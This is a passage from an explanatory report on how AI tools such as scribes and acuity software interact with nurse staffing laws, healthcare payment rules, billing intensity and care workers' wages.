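A staffing ratio can raise nurses' pay as well as lighten their workloads, because hospitals that must hire have to compete for staff. *California's Minimum-Nurse-Staffing Legislation and Nurses' Wages* (Mark, Harless and Spetz, 2009) found that registered nurses' pay in some California metropolitan areas grew up to 12% more between 2000 and 2006 than in metropolitan areas outside the state. *Legislating Labor Demand in the Hospital Sector*, which used data from all US states from 1992 to 2008, also found higher wages, which drew nurses to California.

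*The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) found in hospital records that staffing improved on medical and surgical wards, but two national surveys showed no change in the total number of hospital nurses or their hours, and at most a modest effect on wages. Both findings can be true if hospitals moved nurses to these wards from other units or from jobs away from the bedside. In that case, some of the nursing time that patients on these wards gained was lost by people elsewhere.

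The law may also have made nurses' work safer. *California's nurse-to-patient ratio law and occupational injury* (J. Paul Leigh and colleagues, 2015) estimates that injuries and illnesses among the state's registered nurses were about 32% lower than they would have been without the law. The estimate compares one state with the rest of the country, so other changes in California's hospitals at the same time could explain part of the difference. Aiken and colleagues found less burnout among nurses whose workloads met California's standard, in all three states, but that comparison has the same weakness as their findings on deaths.

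Nurses' unions feared from the start that hospitals would pay for the extra nurses by cutting aides, clerks and cleaners and giving their work to nurses. Cook and colleagues could not test this directly, but they found that hospitals were not replacing registered nurses with less-trained licensed vocational nurses. A study in *Health Affairs* reached a similar conclusion and found that the law added about half an hour of nursing per patient day, according to Becker's ASC Review. Neither finding establishes what happened to the workers who clean rooms and deliver meals.

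### Nursing homes: hours instead of heads

Nursing homes usually have to meet a minimum number of hours per resident day, meaning nursing hours worked divided by residents present. California's rule divides direct caregivers' hours by the average number of residents, so it does not guarantee any particular resident that much care (California Department of Public Health, *AFL 19-16*). If AI halves the time an aide spends on records, the home still has to pay for the same aide hours. Residents may gain, provided managers do not use the aides to replace kitchen or laundry staff.

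Evidence from earlier rules suggests that some managers would. Min Chen and David Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and unintended consequences of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes*, studied California and Ohio after both states raised their minimums. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average. But the rules treated all direct care staff alike and did not cover other staff, so homes relied more on aides relative to professional nurses and cut staff outside direct care. Some of the gain to residents therefore meant losses for other workers. Residents still seem to have benefited overall, since severe violations fell and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved.

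Jordan Matsudaira's *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (2014) examined California nursing homes that had to add staff under an earlier minimum and found no clear improvement in the quality of care. His companion paper, *Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market?*, found that homes that had to hire more aides did not raise aides' wages relative to other homes. Minimum hours may therefore create jobs for aides without improving their pay, unlike the ratios that seem to have raised nurses' wages.

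A later change in California shows how much the effect of a staffing minimum depends on enforcement. In 2018 the state raised its minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours per resident day, of which 2.4 had to come from nurse aides. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared California with neighboring states that changed nothing. Aide hours rose by 6.5% and total nursing hours by 4.8%, but only about 70% of homes met the new aide requirement. The increases imply that the average home was already providing about 3.8 hours before the change, more than the new total. A minimum mostly affects homes below it, and homes above it could still reduce hours if AI made those hours seem unnecessary.

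### The US federal minimum

The first federal staffing minimum for US nursing homes lasted less than two years, and most of it never took effect. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates nursing homes that accept public insurance, issued the rule in 2024. It called for 3.48 nursing hours per resident day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse on site at all times, according to GIV Healthcare's *CMS repeals 2024 nursing home staffing mandate*.

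A home with 100 residents would have needed 55 registered-nurse hours a day, 245 aide hours, and another 48 hours from any nursing staff. The older federal rule, which remains in force, requires a registered nurse for eight hours a day, about a seventh of the 55 hours.

Republican-led states and industry groups sued over the Biden-era staffing rule, calling it an existential threat to nursing homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). In April 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the requirement that nursing homes have a nurse at all hours because CMS had exceeded its authority, and the agency did not appeal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities*. A second federal court ruled against the standards in June. Congress then barred the government from enforcing them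 until September 30, 2034, according to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. CMS formally repealed the standards in December 2025. HHS (2025), CMS's parent department, presented the repeal as a way to expand access to care in rural and tribal areas.

CMS estimated that the rule would cost $43 billion over ten years. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania projected that it would save 13,000 lives a year. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Finance Committee, repeats that figure. Over ten years, the two estimates imply a cost of about $330,000 per life saved. If each of those residents lived two more years, a year of life would cost $165,000, slightly above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US health economists often treat as the limit of good value. The cost would have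 been easier to forecast than the benefit, since studies of state rules found mixed effects on quality.

State minimums still apply in the 39 states that had them in 2021. Elsewhere, a home that adopts AI charting can cut nursing hours as long as inspectors still judge its staffing sufficient, and they have no federal number to check it against. Iowa inspectors issued 87 citations to 66 homes for insufficient nursing staff in fiscal year 2026, more than in any other state, according to News From The States' *Iowa nursing homes lead the nation in short-staffing violations* (2026). The count alone doesn't show whether Iowa has worse staffing or stricter inspectors than other states.

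LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, was among the groups that sued over the old staffing rule. Its *Senators Introduce Nursing Home Staffing Standards Bill* describes a Senate bill that would set a new minimum for staffing hours by statute. The government would study staffing every four years, and regulators would update the standards after each study, but could never set them below the bill's minimum. Even if AI reduced the work in a nursing home, the home would still have to provide at least that many hours.

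### Cost, closures and rigidity

Hospitals' main objection to ratios is that some cannot afford or find the nurses. Crawford (2026) reports in *Ohio nurses are overwhelmed. Could a mandatory staffing ratio help?* that rural providers in Ohio made this argument in June 2026 against a mandate that nurses there want. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, disputed such objections in *Pennsylvania Nurses Are Overloaded, Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which discusses whether more nurses could save hospitals money. Queensland's experience suggests they can, but a hospital gets the savings from shorter stays only if it can use the empty beds or if someone pays it to keep stays short.

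*California's Minimum Nurse-Staffing Law and its Impact on Hospital Closure* provides the most worrying evidence. It found that after the law passed, California hospitals closed at 2.25 times the rate of matched hospitals elsewhere, and emergency departments at 2.84 times the rate. The hospitals with the lowest staffing before the law were the most affected. In the same years, California also required hospitals to strengthen their buildings against earthquakes, which poorly staffed hospitals may have been less able to afford. The study therefore probably overstates the effect of ratios, but it does not seem safe to assume that the effect is zero. Any closures that ratios cause would reduce some patients' access to care, even if nurses elsewhere have lighter workloads.

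Ratios are also rigid. If the limit is five patients per nurse, a ward with 30 patients needs six nurses, and it needs a seventh when one more patient arrives. Lawmakers can soften this in several ways. The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2697* (2023) sets ratios but lets a unit depart from its staffing plan for up to 12 hours at a time, six times in 30 days. Some small hospitals there can vary from the ratios for two years if a committee of managers and nurses agrees. California supplements its ratio with a state-reviewed system for judging how much care each patient needs, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022). The ratio is then a minimum, and the sickest patients should get more care.

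A fixed ratio can prevent a hospital from using the time AI saves to treat more patients. In the earlier example, AI saved 20 nurses the equivalent of one shift, enough for a nurse to care for five more patients. If the hospital is turning patients away because it can't find staff, a fixed ratio keeps those five waiting so that 100 others can have more attention or their nurses more rest. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how tired the nurses were before and how ill the people waiting are. If the hospital has empty beds and would otherwise respond to the saved time by cutting a nurse, the ratio doesn't keep anyone waiting.

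Defenders of ratios can fairly reply that a weak study of staffing laws doesn't prove staffing is unimportant. According to the review of workload tools, it is very unlikely that low staffing causes no harm, and the daily data support that view. But US hospitals were adding nurses regardless of ratio laws. Nursing hours per patient day on general wards rose by 11.5% between 2004 and 2011, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*. Researchers therefore have to separate a law's effect from the national trend, and a ratio close to what hospitals already do will change little.

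### Whether a remote nurse or a program counts

Virtual nurses work by video from another location, often taking patients' histories, explaining discharge instructions or watching for falls. They can save bedside nurses time or add to their work. For example, in Wells and Park's composite account, an unfamiliar virtual nurse sends a bedside nurse to check on a patient in another room.

Whether a staffing law counts remote nurses toward the ratio could matter more than the time they save. Suppose a ward with 30 patients and a limit of five patients per nurse replaces one of its six nurses with a remote one. If the remote nurse counts, the ward still meets the limit, but each nurse on the ward now has six patients who may need help getting out of bed.

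California's regulations make it difficult for a hospital to use a remote nurse to meet its staffing ratios. They count only licensed nurses who provide direct patient care, and they forbid hospitals from averaging patients across the nurses on a unit. The state can grant exceptions. The California Hospital Association describes one in which a hospital could care for four intensive-care patients with one experienced intensive-care nurse and a less experienced colleague, instead of two experienced nurses. A hospital might seek similar permission for a team with a remote nurse.

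Oregon's law is more flexible. If a majority of the staffing committee agrees, a unit trying an "innovative care model" can fill up to half of its required registered-nurse posts with other clinical staff, and the committee must reapprove the model every two years. Clinical staff must hold a state license or certificate and provide direct care, which rules out software. The definition does not explicitly require them to be in the building, so a remote practical nurse might qualify. On a 30-patient ward, replacing half of the required nurses would leave three, each effectively responsible for ten patients. AI that shortened their paperwork would make such a plan easier to propose. The committee has equal numbers of managers and staff, so the staff can block it. The Oregon Legislature kept the clause when it amended the law in 2025.

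Senator Alex Padilla's *Nurse Staffing Standards for Hospital Patient Safety and Quality Care Act* (2025), which Congress has not passed, would limit nurses on medical and surgical wards to four patients each. It would forbid hospitals from counting video monitors toward the ratio or using technology in place of a nurse's judgment. The limit would apply only "with a full complement of ancillary and support staff", and hospitals would have to record support staff hours on each shift. These provisions would stop hospitals from counting remote nurses toward the ratio or cutting aides, two of the easiest ways to claim the time that technology saves. A Florida Senate bill, *SB 332* (2025), also proposed that cameras could not replace a nurse's direct observation.

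State laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly protect nurses' professional role without setting how many nurses a facility must have. Oregon barred AI from using nursing titles, according to ANA-NY's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025). California's AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, forbids health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a license, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979*. Under that law, an AI program cannot take a nurse's patient assignment, but a hospital can still use AI to help each nurse and then assign that nurse more patients, up to the limit set by the staffing ratio.

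The union wanted a broader law. National Nurses United's *Keep Health Care in Human Hands* (2026) listed clinical documentation among the tasks the bill would bar AI from performing, a ban that could have covered many AI scribes. The union also warned that employers might put labor savings ahead of safe staffing. The California Hospital Association replied, in Farouk (2026), *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, that AI reduces non-clinical work and burnout. According to its *Bill Tracker*, the association became neutral after lawmakers amended the bill. Nurses may be better off with the narrower law if the ratio stops hospitals from filling the time that scribes save with more patients. The union's warning is more persuasive in states without ratios.

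Acuity software is harder to regulate because it can increase the number of patients per nurse without replacing anyone. California hospitals cannot use it to exceed the legal limit, but if a program scores a ward's patients as less needy, a hospital that had been giving each nurse four patients could give each of them five. AB 1979 requires facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when they use clinical decision support. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* quotes the definition of such systems, which covers AI that aids decisions on "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment". A score that determines only how many nurses to schedule may not meet that definition. Padilla's bill would address this more directly by making hospitals disclose every factor, assumption and value in their acuity method. Nurses could then see whether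 a new documentation tool had lowered the hours of care that the method assigns to their patients.

No study of staffing ratios appears to have tested an AI tool. The studies of California's hospital law mostly used data from 2008 or earlier, and Queensland's data ended in 2018, the year the nursing-home rule studied by Bowblis and Brunt took effect. *Citation Network Analysis of Nurse Staffing Research from the Past Two Decades* sorted research published between 2000 and 2022 into five groups, none of them about AI. A hospital chain with sites in California and in a state without ratios could run such a test by introducing the same AI nursing scribe in both states at randomly chosen times. Researchers would need to record patients per nurse, time at the bedside, breaks, and the hours of aides and clerks. If the ledger is right, patient loads should rise only where the law allows, and California's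 aides should be the workers most at risk.

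## Payment rules: how fees move gains between providers, insurers and patients

Where the law lets an employer fill a worker's freed time with another client, the value of doing so depends on what the payer pays for. A hospital, clinic or care agency (the provider) may receive money for each visit, admission, person enrolled or minute of care, or it may have to work within a fixed public budget.

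### One freed minute, five payment forms

Suppose a worker costs $1 a minute, and the payer's rates work out to $1.50 for each minute of work a client is expected to need. An AI tool then frees one minute of the worker's time. The table shows what the provider gains from three uses of that minute, before paying the software vendor.

| Payment form | Another visit to an existing client | A new client | Not paying the worker for the minute |
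|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per visit or procedure | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Fixed payment per admission | $0 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Fixed payment per enrolled person | $0 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Payment per minute of care | $0 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| Fixed public budget | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |

When a provider is paid per visit, 30 freed minutes make room for another half-hour visit. The provider earns another $45 with no increase in payroll, the payer spends $45 more, and a client gets an appointment. The payer can reclaim the gain by cutting the fee. If every visit now takes 29 minutes instead of 30, a fee of $43.50 would leave the provider with the same margin per minute as before.

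Medicare pays for most hospital stays with a fixed sum per admission. If nurses spend time freed by AI with patients, the hospital gains nothing financially unless the extra attention prevents a complication that it would have to treat at its own expense. The hospital does gain if it employs fewer nurses, or if it discharges patients sooner and fills the beds. A clinic paid per enrolled person likewise receives the same monthly sum whether a patient comes in twice or not at all. Extra visits take up the clinic's time and bring in no money, so it gains more by enrolling more people.

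A public department with a fixed budget can use the freed time to serve more people, but it receives no more money for doing so. Kingston's social workers were in roughly this position when the council expected them to absorb new cases. The dollar in the last column is saved only if the department leaves a post empty.

Of the five payment rules, only payment per minute can make a provider lose money by saving time. Many English councils buy home care this way. The home-care worker described earlier lost about £8.50 a day by leaving each of ten half-hour visits four minutes early. At a hypothetical council rate of £24 an hour, her agency also lost £16 in income for those 40 minutes. It saved £8.50 on her pay, so it was about £7.50 worse off, and it still had to pay for the software. The council saved the whole £16.

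If the carer stays the full half hour instead, no one loses money and each client gets four more minutes of help or company. Per-minute payment therefore gives the agency a reason to let clients keep the freed time, but little reason to buy the tool. The council can still take that time back later by cutting the planned visit from 30 minutes to 26. If the carer already writes her notes unpaid at home, the tool doesn't reduce the bill.

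### When Medicare stopped paying for therapy minutes

Until October 1, 2019, US Medicare paid skilled nursing facilities a daily rate that depended heavily on how many minutes of therapy a patient received in a week. These facilities give short-term care, including physical and occupational therapy, to people leaving hospital. The top payment category began at 720 minutes, so one more minute of therapy could raise the payment for every day of the week. Medicare then began setting the rate by the patient's diagnosis and needs, under a system called the Patient Driven Payment Model. Extra therapy minutes now add to a facility's costs without raising its payment.

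Skilled nursing facilities cut therapy staffing within months of Medicare's switch to the Patient Driven Payment Model (McGarry et al., 2021, *Medicare's New Patient Driven Payment Model Resulted In Reductions In Therapy Staffing In Skilled Nursing Facilities*). Patients with hip fractures received about 13% less therapy after the change, but they were no more likely to return to hospital, and their ability to move and care for themselves at discharge was about the same (Rahman et al., 2022, *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization and Patient Outcomes in US Skilled Nursing Facilities*).

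Some of the earlier therapy may have done little for patients and been provided because Medicare paid for it. Alternatively, the reduction in therapy may have caused harm that was too small or too slow to appear in these measures, since a patient can leave on schedule and still walk less well a year later. The loss to therapists is clearer, because facilities bought fewer hours of their work.

Medicare meant the new system to cost the same as the old one, but payments rose by about 5%. Medicare cut them by 4.6% in two steps, in October 2022 and October 2023, so for three years facilities had both higher payments and smaller therapy payrolls. Although the change had nothing to do with AI, it altered what AI would be worth to a facility. A therapist who finished notes sooner could have provided more billable therapy under the old rules, whereas the facility now gains by needing fewer therapists.

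### How AI scribes can raise the price of a visit

The fee for a visit usually varies. US doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, and higher levels pay more. Coding intensity is the share of visits or admissions billed at the higher-paid levels. An AI scribe can raise a clinic's income by increasing coding intensity, even if the clinic sees no more patients.

Since 2021, the billing level of an office visit has depended on either the complexity of the physician's decisions or the physician's total time on the case that day. Suppose a physician spends 24 minutes with an established patient and eight on the note. The 32-minute total passes the 30-minute threshold for the fourth of five levels. If an AI scribe cuts the note to four minutes, the total falls to 28 and the visit drops to the third level. The rules thus penalize a physician who honestly bills the shorter time, but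 reward one who bills on complexity instead, because the scribe's more detailed note helps to justify the higher level.

Medicare values each service in relative value units (RVUs), and the work RVU is the part for the physician's effort. In a January 2026 JAMA Network Open study, UCSF researchers examined nearly 1.2 million outpatient encounters with 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe produced 1.81 more RVUs a week (5.8%) and had 0.80 more encounters a week (2.8%) than those who did not.

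These percentages imply about 31 units and 29 encounters a week before the scribe, or 1.09 units per encounter. If the extra encounters were of average value, they account for roughly 0.87 of the 1.81 units gained, or just under half. The rest came from more units per encounter. Coding an established patient's visit at the fourth level instead of the third adds 0.62 work RVUs, so about three such changes every two weeks, or one visit in 20, would be enough to explain the rest. The physicians may also have done more during each visit, but the data cannot separate extra services from changes in coding.

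The much-quoted UCSF estimate of $3,044 a year in added revenue is 1.81 units a week multiplied by 52 weeks and by Medicare's 2025 rate of $32.35 per unit. It seems to leave out the part of the fee that covers a practice's running costs, and private insurers often pay more than Medicare, so the true figure is probably higher. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota says an AI scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. If the gain were only $3,044, the vendor would receive more than all of it. Neprash expects some organizations to press clinicians for more visits to recover the cost.

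The UCSF physicians volunteered to use the scribe, and all worked for one health system. The study found no difference in the share of claims that insurers denied, which suggests the notes met insurers' standards. The finding does not show the codes were right, because an insurer can pay a claim without reading the note.

### What the claims data show

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the US market research company Trilliant Health, compares the share of visits that six large health systems billed at the top two levels in 2018 and 2024. All six had publicly announced that they were adopting AI scribes.

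| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Trilliant Health puts the rise at 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and seven to 12 for established ones. That is a large change in what payers buy, but the comparison cannot show that scribes caused it. It includes no similar systems without scribes, and it starts in 2018, years before most clinicians had one. The period also includes the 2021 change in billing rules, which removed the lowest code for new patients and made the visit level depend less on the recorded history and examination.

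Coding intensity was also rising elsewhere. An earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that the share of emergency visits billed at the second-highest level rose from 32.5% in 2018 to 39.6% in 2023. In urgent care centers, the equivalent share for new patients rose from 34.0% to 40.6%. Whatever caused this national increase could also have raised bills at the six systems.

Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group, estimated that more aggressive billing made possible by AI had added about $2.3 billion to health spending, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. About $663 million of this was for hospital admissions and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The total is a small share of US health spending, which exceeds $5 trillion a year, but it would grow if the practice spread.

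The company also examined tens of thousands of births. Many more mothers had a recorded diagnosis of acute anemia after heavy bleeding, but many never received a transfusion or other suitable treatment. These diagnoses added about $22 million to spending in 2023 and 2024. Some of the women may have had mild anemia that needed little care. In those cases, the diagnosis was correct, but the insurer paid more for the same treatment.

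Blue Health Intelligence inferred AI's role indirectly. Its chief product officer, Luke Chalker, told TechTarget that billing had jumped at some facilities but not others, that neither the patients nor their care seemed to explain the jump, and that hospitals were adopting AI scribes at the same time. New coding software, consultants or billing staff could have had the same effect. A stronger study would first establish which hospitals had a scribe and when each one started. The UCLA trial offers a better opportunity to compare physicians' bills because it assigned scribes at random.

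Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) describes a workshop at the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US research body, where insurers and providers agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said that good data for that year did not yet exist. Their agreement is informative because insurers and providers have opposite interests, but neither could separate the effect of scribes from other causes.

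### Better records or overbilling

A visit can move up a level for several reasons, and they have different consequences for the people who pay.

| Reason for the higher bill | Did the care change? | Do the rules allow it? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is sicker | Yes | Yes | Test results and later illness |
| The physician used the freed time to deal with more problems | Yes | Yes | Compare recordings from before and after |
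| The physician used to bill too little | No | Yes | Ask independent coders to re-grade older visits |
| The note or code overstates the visit | No | No | Compare the recording with the note and the bill |

Trilliant Health favors the third explanation, that physicians may have billed too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for fraud. It considers fraud unlikely because vendors or physicians at unrelated systems would have to conspire. That argument is weaker than it looks, since several hospitals can buy the same software with the same settings. If a program suggests the higher code whenever two are defensible, bills rise wherever it is used, without any physician intending to cheat.

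The company's other argument is stronger. A scribe leaves a record of what the physician and patient said and how long they talked, so an auditor can check a bill against the visit if the provider keeps the recording. For older visits, auditors had only the physician's note.

Even accurate records can cost payers more for the same care. Allison Oakes, Trilliant Health's chief research officer, told TechTarget that patients are not necessarily getting more or better care as billing codes rise, and asked whether the billing rules need to change. Some patients pay for this through their premiums, and others pay directly. Neprash gives the example of a scribe that helps turn a preventive visit into a visit about a specific problem. US insurance usually covers preventive visits in full but charges patients for part of a visit about a specific problem, so a remark about a sore knee could lead to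 an unexpected bill.

Hospitals dispute that there is much overbilling. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to an aging population, more chronic disease, changed coding guidelines and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital. Moving simpler cases can raise the average complexity of both settings. If a hospital's patients have severity scores of 10, 6 and 5 and a clinic's have 3, 2 and 1, moving the 5 to the clinic raises the hospital's average from 7 to 8 and the clinic's from 2 to 2.75, although nobody has become sicker.

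The AHA also reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. This is poor evidence against the insurers, because hospitals' own diagnosis codes determine the index. More intensive coding would raise it just as sicker patients would.

### Insurers' replies

Some insurers now automatically pay higher-level claims at a lower level, a practice hospitals call downcoding. According to the AHA, these programs often cut payment without reviewing the medical record, and insurers often reverse the cut when a provider appeals. The AHA does not give a reversal rate, and insurers would probably describe their programs differently.

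A blanket rule can hurt clinics that haven't changed their billing. Suppose a clinic bills 100 visits, half at $90 and half at $130, for a total of $11,000. After it buys a scribe, it bills 60 at the higher price and receives $11,400. The insurer then pays one in six of the higher claims at the lower price, which removes $400 and returns its spending to the original level. A second clinic without a scribe still bills 50 visits at $130, and the same rule costs it about $333. The second clinic now has a reason to buy a scribe, and both clinics have to spend staff time on appeals.

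Providers adopt software that improves billing, and insurers adopt software to counter it. Suhas Gondi, chief medical officer of the company Health Strategy, described this to Axios as an "AI arms race". He also argues that lower administrative costs do not lead to lower prices without competition, and a few large companies dominate many US health care markets. If he is right, patients are unlikely to receive the gains from either side's software, but they may pay for both through their premiums.

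### Medicare's 2.5% efficiency adjustment

Since January 2026, Medicare has claimed productivity gains by reducing the value of many services, on the assumption that physicians become faster at them. CMS cut the work RVUs of about 7,700 services by 2.5%, along with the time it assumes physicians need to perform them, according to *A Halloween “treat”* (Davis, 2025), a blog post for the consultancy McDermott+. These services include operations, scans and diagnostic tests. CMS exempted office visits, behavioral health, care management, maternity care and other services that Medicare prices by time or allows by video.

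CMS calculated the cut by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, from 2021 through 2025, according to Hall Render's *Key Highlights from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). It did not measure how much faster surgeons or radiologists had become. The index tracks the cost of running a medical practice, but its productivity figure comes from the economy as a whole. The cut therefore assumes that operations get faster at the same rate as American business in general. Baumol's argument gives reason to doubt that, and exempting care that Medicare pays for by time fits his argument better.

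More recent data would have produced a 3.6% cut, but CMS chose the smaller figure as a cautious start. It plans to recalculate the cut every three years, next in 2029. If each round cut the work RVUs of these services by 2.5%, they would be 9.6% below their 2025 level after the fourth round in 2035.

The money goes back into Medicare's payments to providers rather than to taxpayers. By law, CMS has to offset changes in RVUs so that they do not move Medicare's total spending by more than $20 million. In 2026 it did this by adding 0.49% to the conversion factor, the dollar amount Medicare pays per RVU. The increase applies to every service, including those whose RVUs CMS had just cut.

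Suppose work makes up half the value of both a scan and an office visit, and no other fee changes apply. The scan loses 1.25% of its units, but the price per unit rises by 0.49%, so its fee falls by about 0.8%. The visit's fee rises by 0.49%. On $100,000 of Medicare billing, the radiologist loses about $770 and the family doctor gains $490. Patients who pay a percentage of the fee pay slightly less for scans and slightly more for visits.

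The exemption has an odd result for AI because scribes save time mainly on office visits, which Medicare leaves out of the adjustment and now pays slightly more for. A family doctor keeps the time a scribe saves, any extra income from higher codes, and the 0.49% increase. Medicare has a good reason for the exemption, since it has long wanted to pay more for primary care and time with a patient is part of what a visit provides, but time spent writing the note is not part of what a visit provides.

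Physicians' groups object to the cut. The American Medical Association says it reduces payment for 95% of the services physicians provide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment*. The 95% is a share of the types of service on Medicare's list, and office visits are a large part of what Medicare buys. The American College of Radiology argues in *State Scope of Practice Bills Are a Major Topic in 2026* that better scanners and AI tools produce many more images, which take more skill and effort to interpret, so radiologists' workload has not fallen. If that is right, the cut lowers radiologists' pay for an efficiency gain they have not had.

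The ACR also warns that across-the-board cuts may discourage new technology. They could equally encourage it, because the cut is the same whether or not a practice buys the tool. A radiologist who reads scans 10% faster keeps the value of the time saved, minus the fee cut, while one who works at the same speed as before earns less. A cut based on each practice's own speed would discourage adoption much more, because a practice's fees would fall further as it got faster.

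### What changes in 2027

CMS finalized the rules for 2027 on November 4, 2026. The conversion factor falls 2.31%, from $33.40 to $32.63, according to Blake (2026), in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*. Most of the cut comes from the end of a one-year 2.5% increase that Congress granted for 2026, and Congress may still replace the money, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). The cut has little to do with efficiency.

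Budget neutrality now lowers the conversion factor, the price of one unit, by 0.12%. Kent, in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, reports that CMS had expected in July to raise it by 0.53% to offset changes in RVUs. Even so, the conversion factor in 2027 will be 0.9% higher than in 2025. The fee for an office visit whose units did not change rises by the full 0.9%, while the scan in the example ends up about 0.4% below its 2025 fee. Doctors generally cannot charge Medicare patients more to make up for lower fees, but Blake notes that they can stop accepting Medicare patients, who would then bear part of the cost.

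The 2.5% cut stays in place. In July, CMS also proposed applying it to new or revised services whose recommended values do not already allow for faster work, according to the Society of Interventional Radiology's *MPFS CY 2027 Proposed Rule Summary and Impact Analysis*.

In 2027, Medicare will also begin paying 20% less for the cheaper service when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, according to CMS, because the procedure's fee already covers some of the same work. For example, it would pay $104 instead of $130 for a visit on the same day as a $200 procedure. CMS had first proposed a 50% cut. This rule at least targets a specific overlap, but the cut is 20% whether the physician saved ten minutes or none.

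In its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), CMS also asks for comments on larger changes in primary care, including how payment should account for technology and whether to pay practices in advance for a patient's care. It doesn't choose an answer to either question. Advance payment would move family doctors from the first row of the table of payment forms to the third. They would then earn nothing more from extra visits or higher visit codes made possible by an AI scribe, but they could use the time it frees for longer appointments without losing income.

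Paying a fixed sum per enrollee would not end the dispute over coding, because the sum is usually higher for sicker enrollees. Neprash notes that some vendors already advertise AI scribes as a way to record more diagnoses, and more severe ones, for organizations paid this way. According to the AHA, Congress's Medicare advisers reported in 2025 that excessive coding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed sum per enrollee.

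## Wages, jobs and union contracts

Payment rules determine how much money a provider keeps when AI shortens a task, but workers get part of it only if they can claim it. Firms in general seem to pass a small share of productivity gains on to their staff, and care employers have reasons to pass on even less. Nurses' unions in the United States have begun to win contract terms that give nurses a say over AI but no share of the money it saves.

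### When a gain reaches pay

In a simple economic model, a worker and an employer both gain from staying together, and the wage divides that gain. Let *v* be the value of an hour's work, meaning the money it brings in after other running costs. Let *w0* be the worker's next-best wage, which is what she could earn elsewhere, and let *B* be her bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. Her wage is:

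w = w0 + B(v − w0)

The worker gains w − w0 by staying, and the employer gains v − w. Under the formula, she gets the fraction B of the combined gain. If B is 0, she earns only what she could get elsewhere, however productive she becomes.

Suppose an hour of her work brings in $42, she could earn $27 elsewhere, and B is 0.2. Her wage is then $30. The table shows how an AI tool could change that wage.

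| | Value of an hour | Next-best wage | B | Wage | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $42.00 | $27.00 | 0.2 | $30.00 | $12.00 |
| Tool adds 10% to the value | $46.20 | $27.00 | 0.2 | $30.84 | $15.36 |
| Rival employers also gain and raise pay | $46.20 | $28.50 | 0.2 | $32.04 | $14.16 |
| Tool lets less-trained people do the job | $46.20 | $25.00 | 0.2 | $29.24 | $16.96 |
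| Union wins more bargaining power | $46.20 | $27.00 | 0.3 | $32.76 | $13.44 |
| Freed time goes to longer visits at a fixed fee | $42.00 | $27.00 | 0.2 | $30.00 | $12.00 |

When only the value of the worker's work rises, she gets 84 cents of the extra $4.20. The employer keeps the rest and pays the software vendor out of it. Her wage can fall even as her work becomes more valuable if the tool makes her easier to replace. In the last row, clients may benefit a great deal from longer visits, but the employer takes in no more money to share.

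### How much firms share

*Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies that match workers' pay records with their employers' accounts. Where value added per worker (revenue minus bought-in goods and services) is 10% higher, wages are typically 0.5 to 1.5% higher. For the worker in the table, that would be 15 to 45 cents more an hour, or 4 to 11% of the $4.20 gain. Her bargaining power would then be well below the 0.2 in the example.

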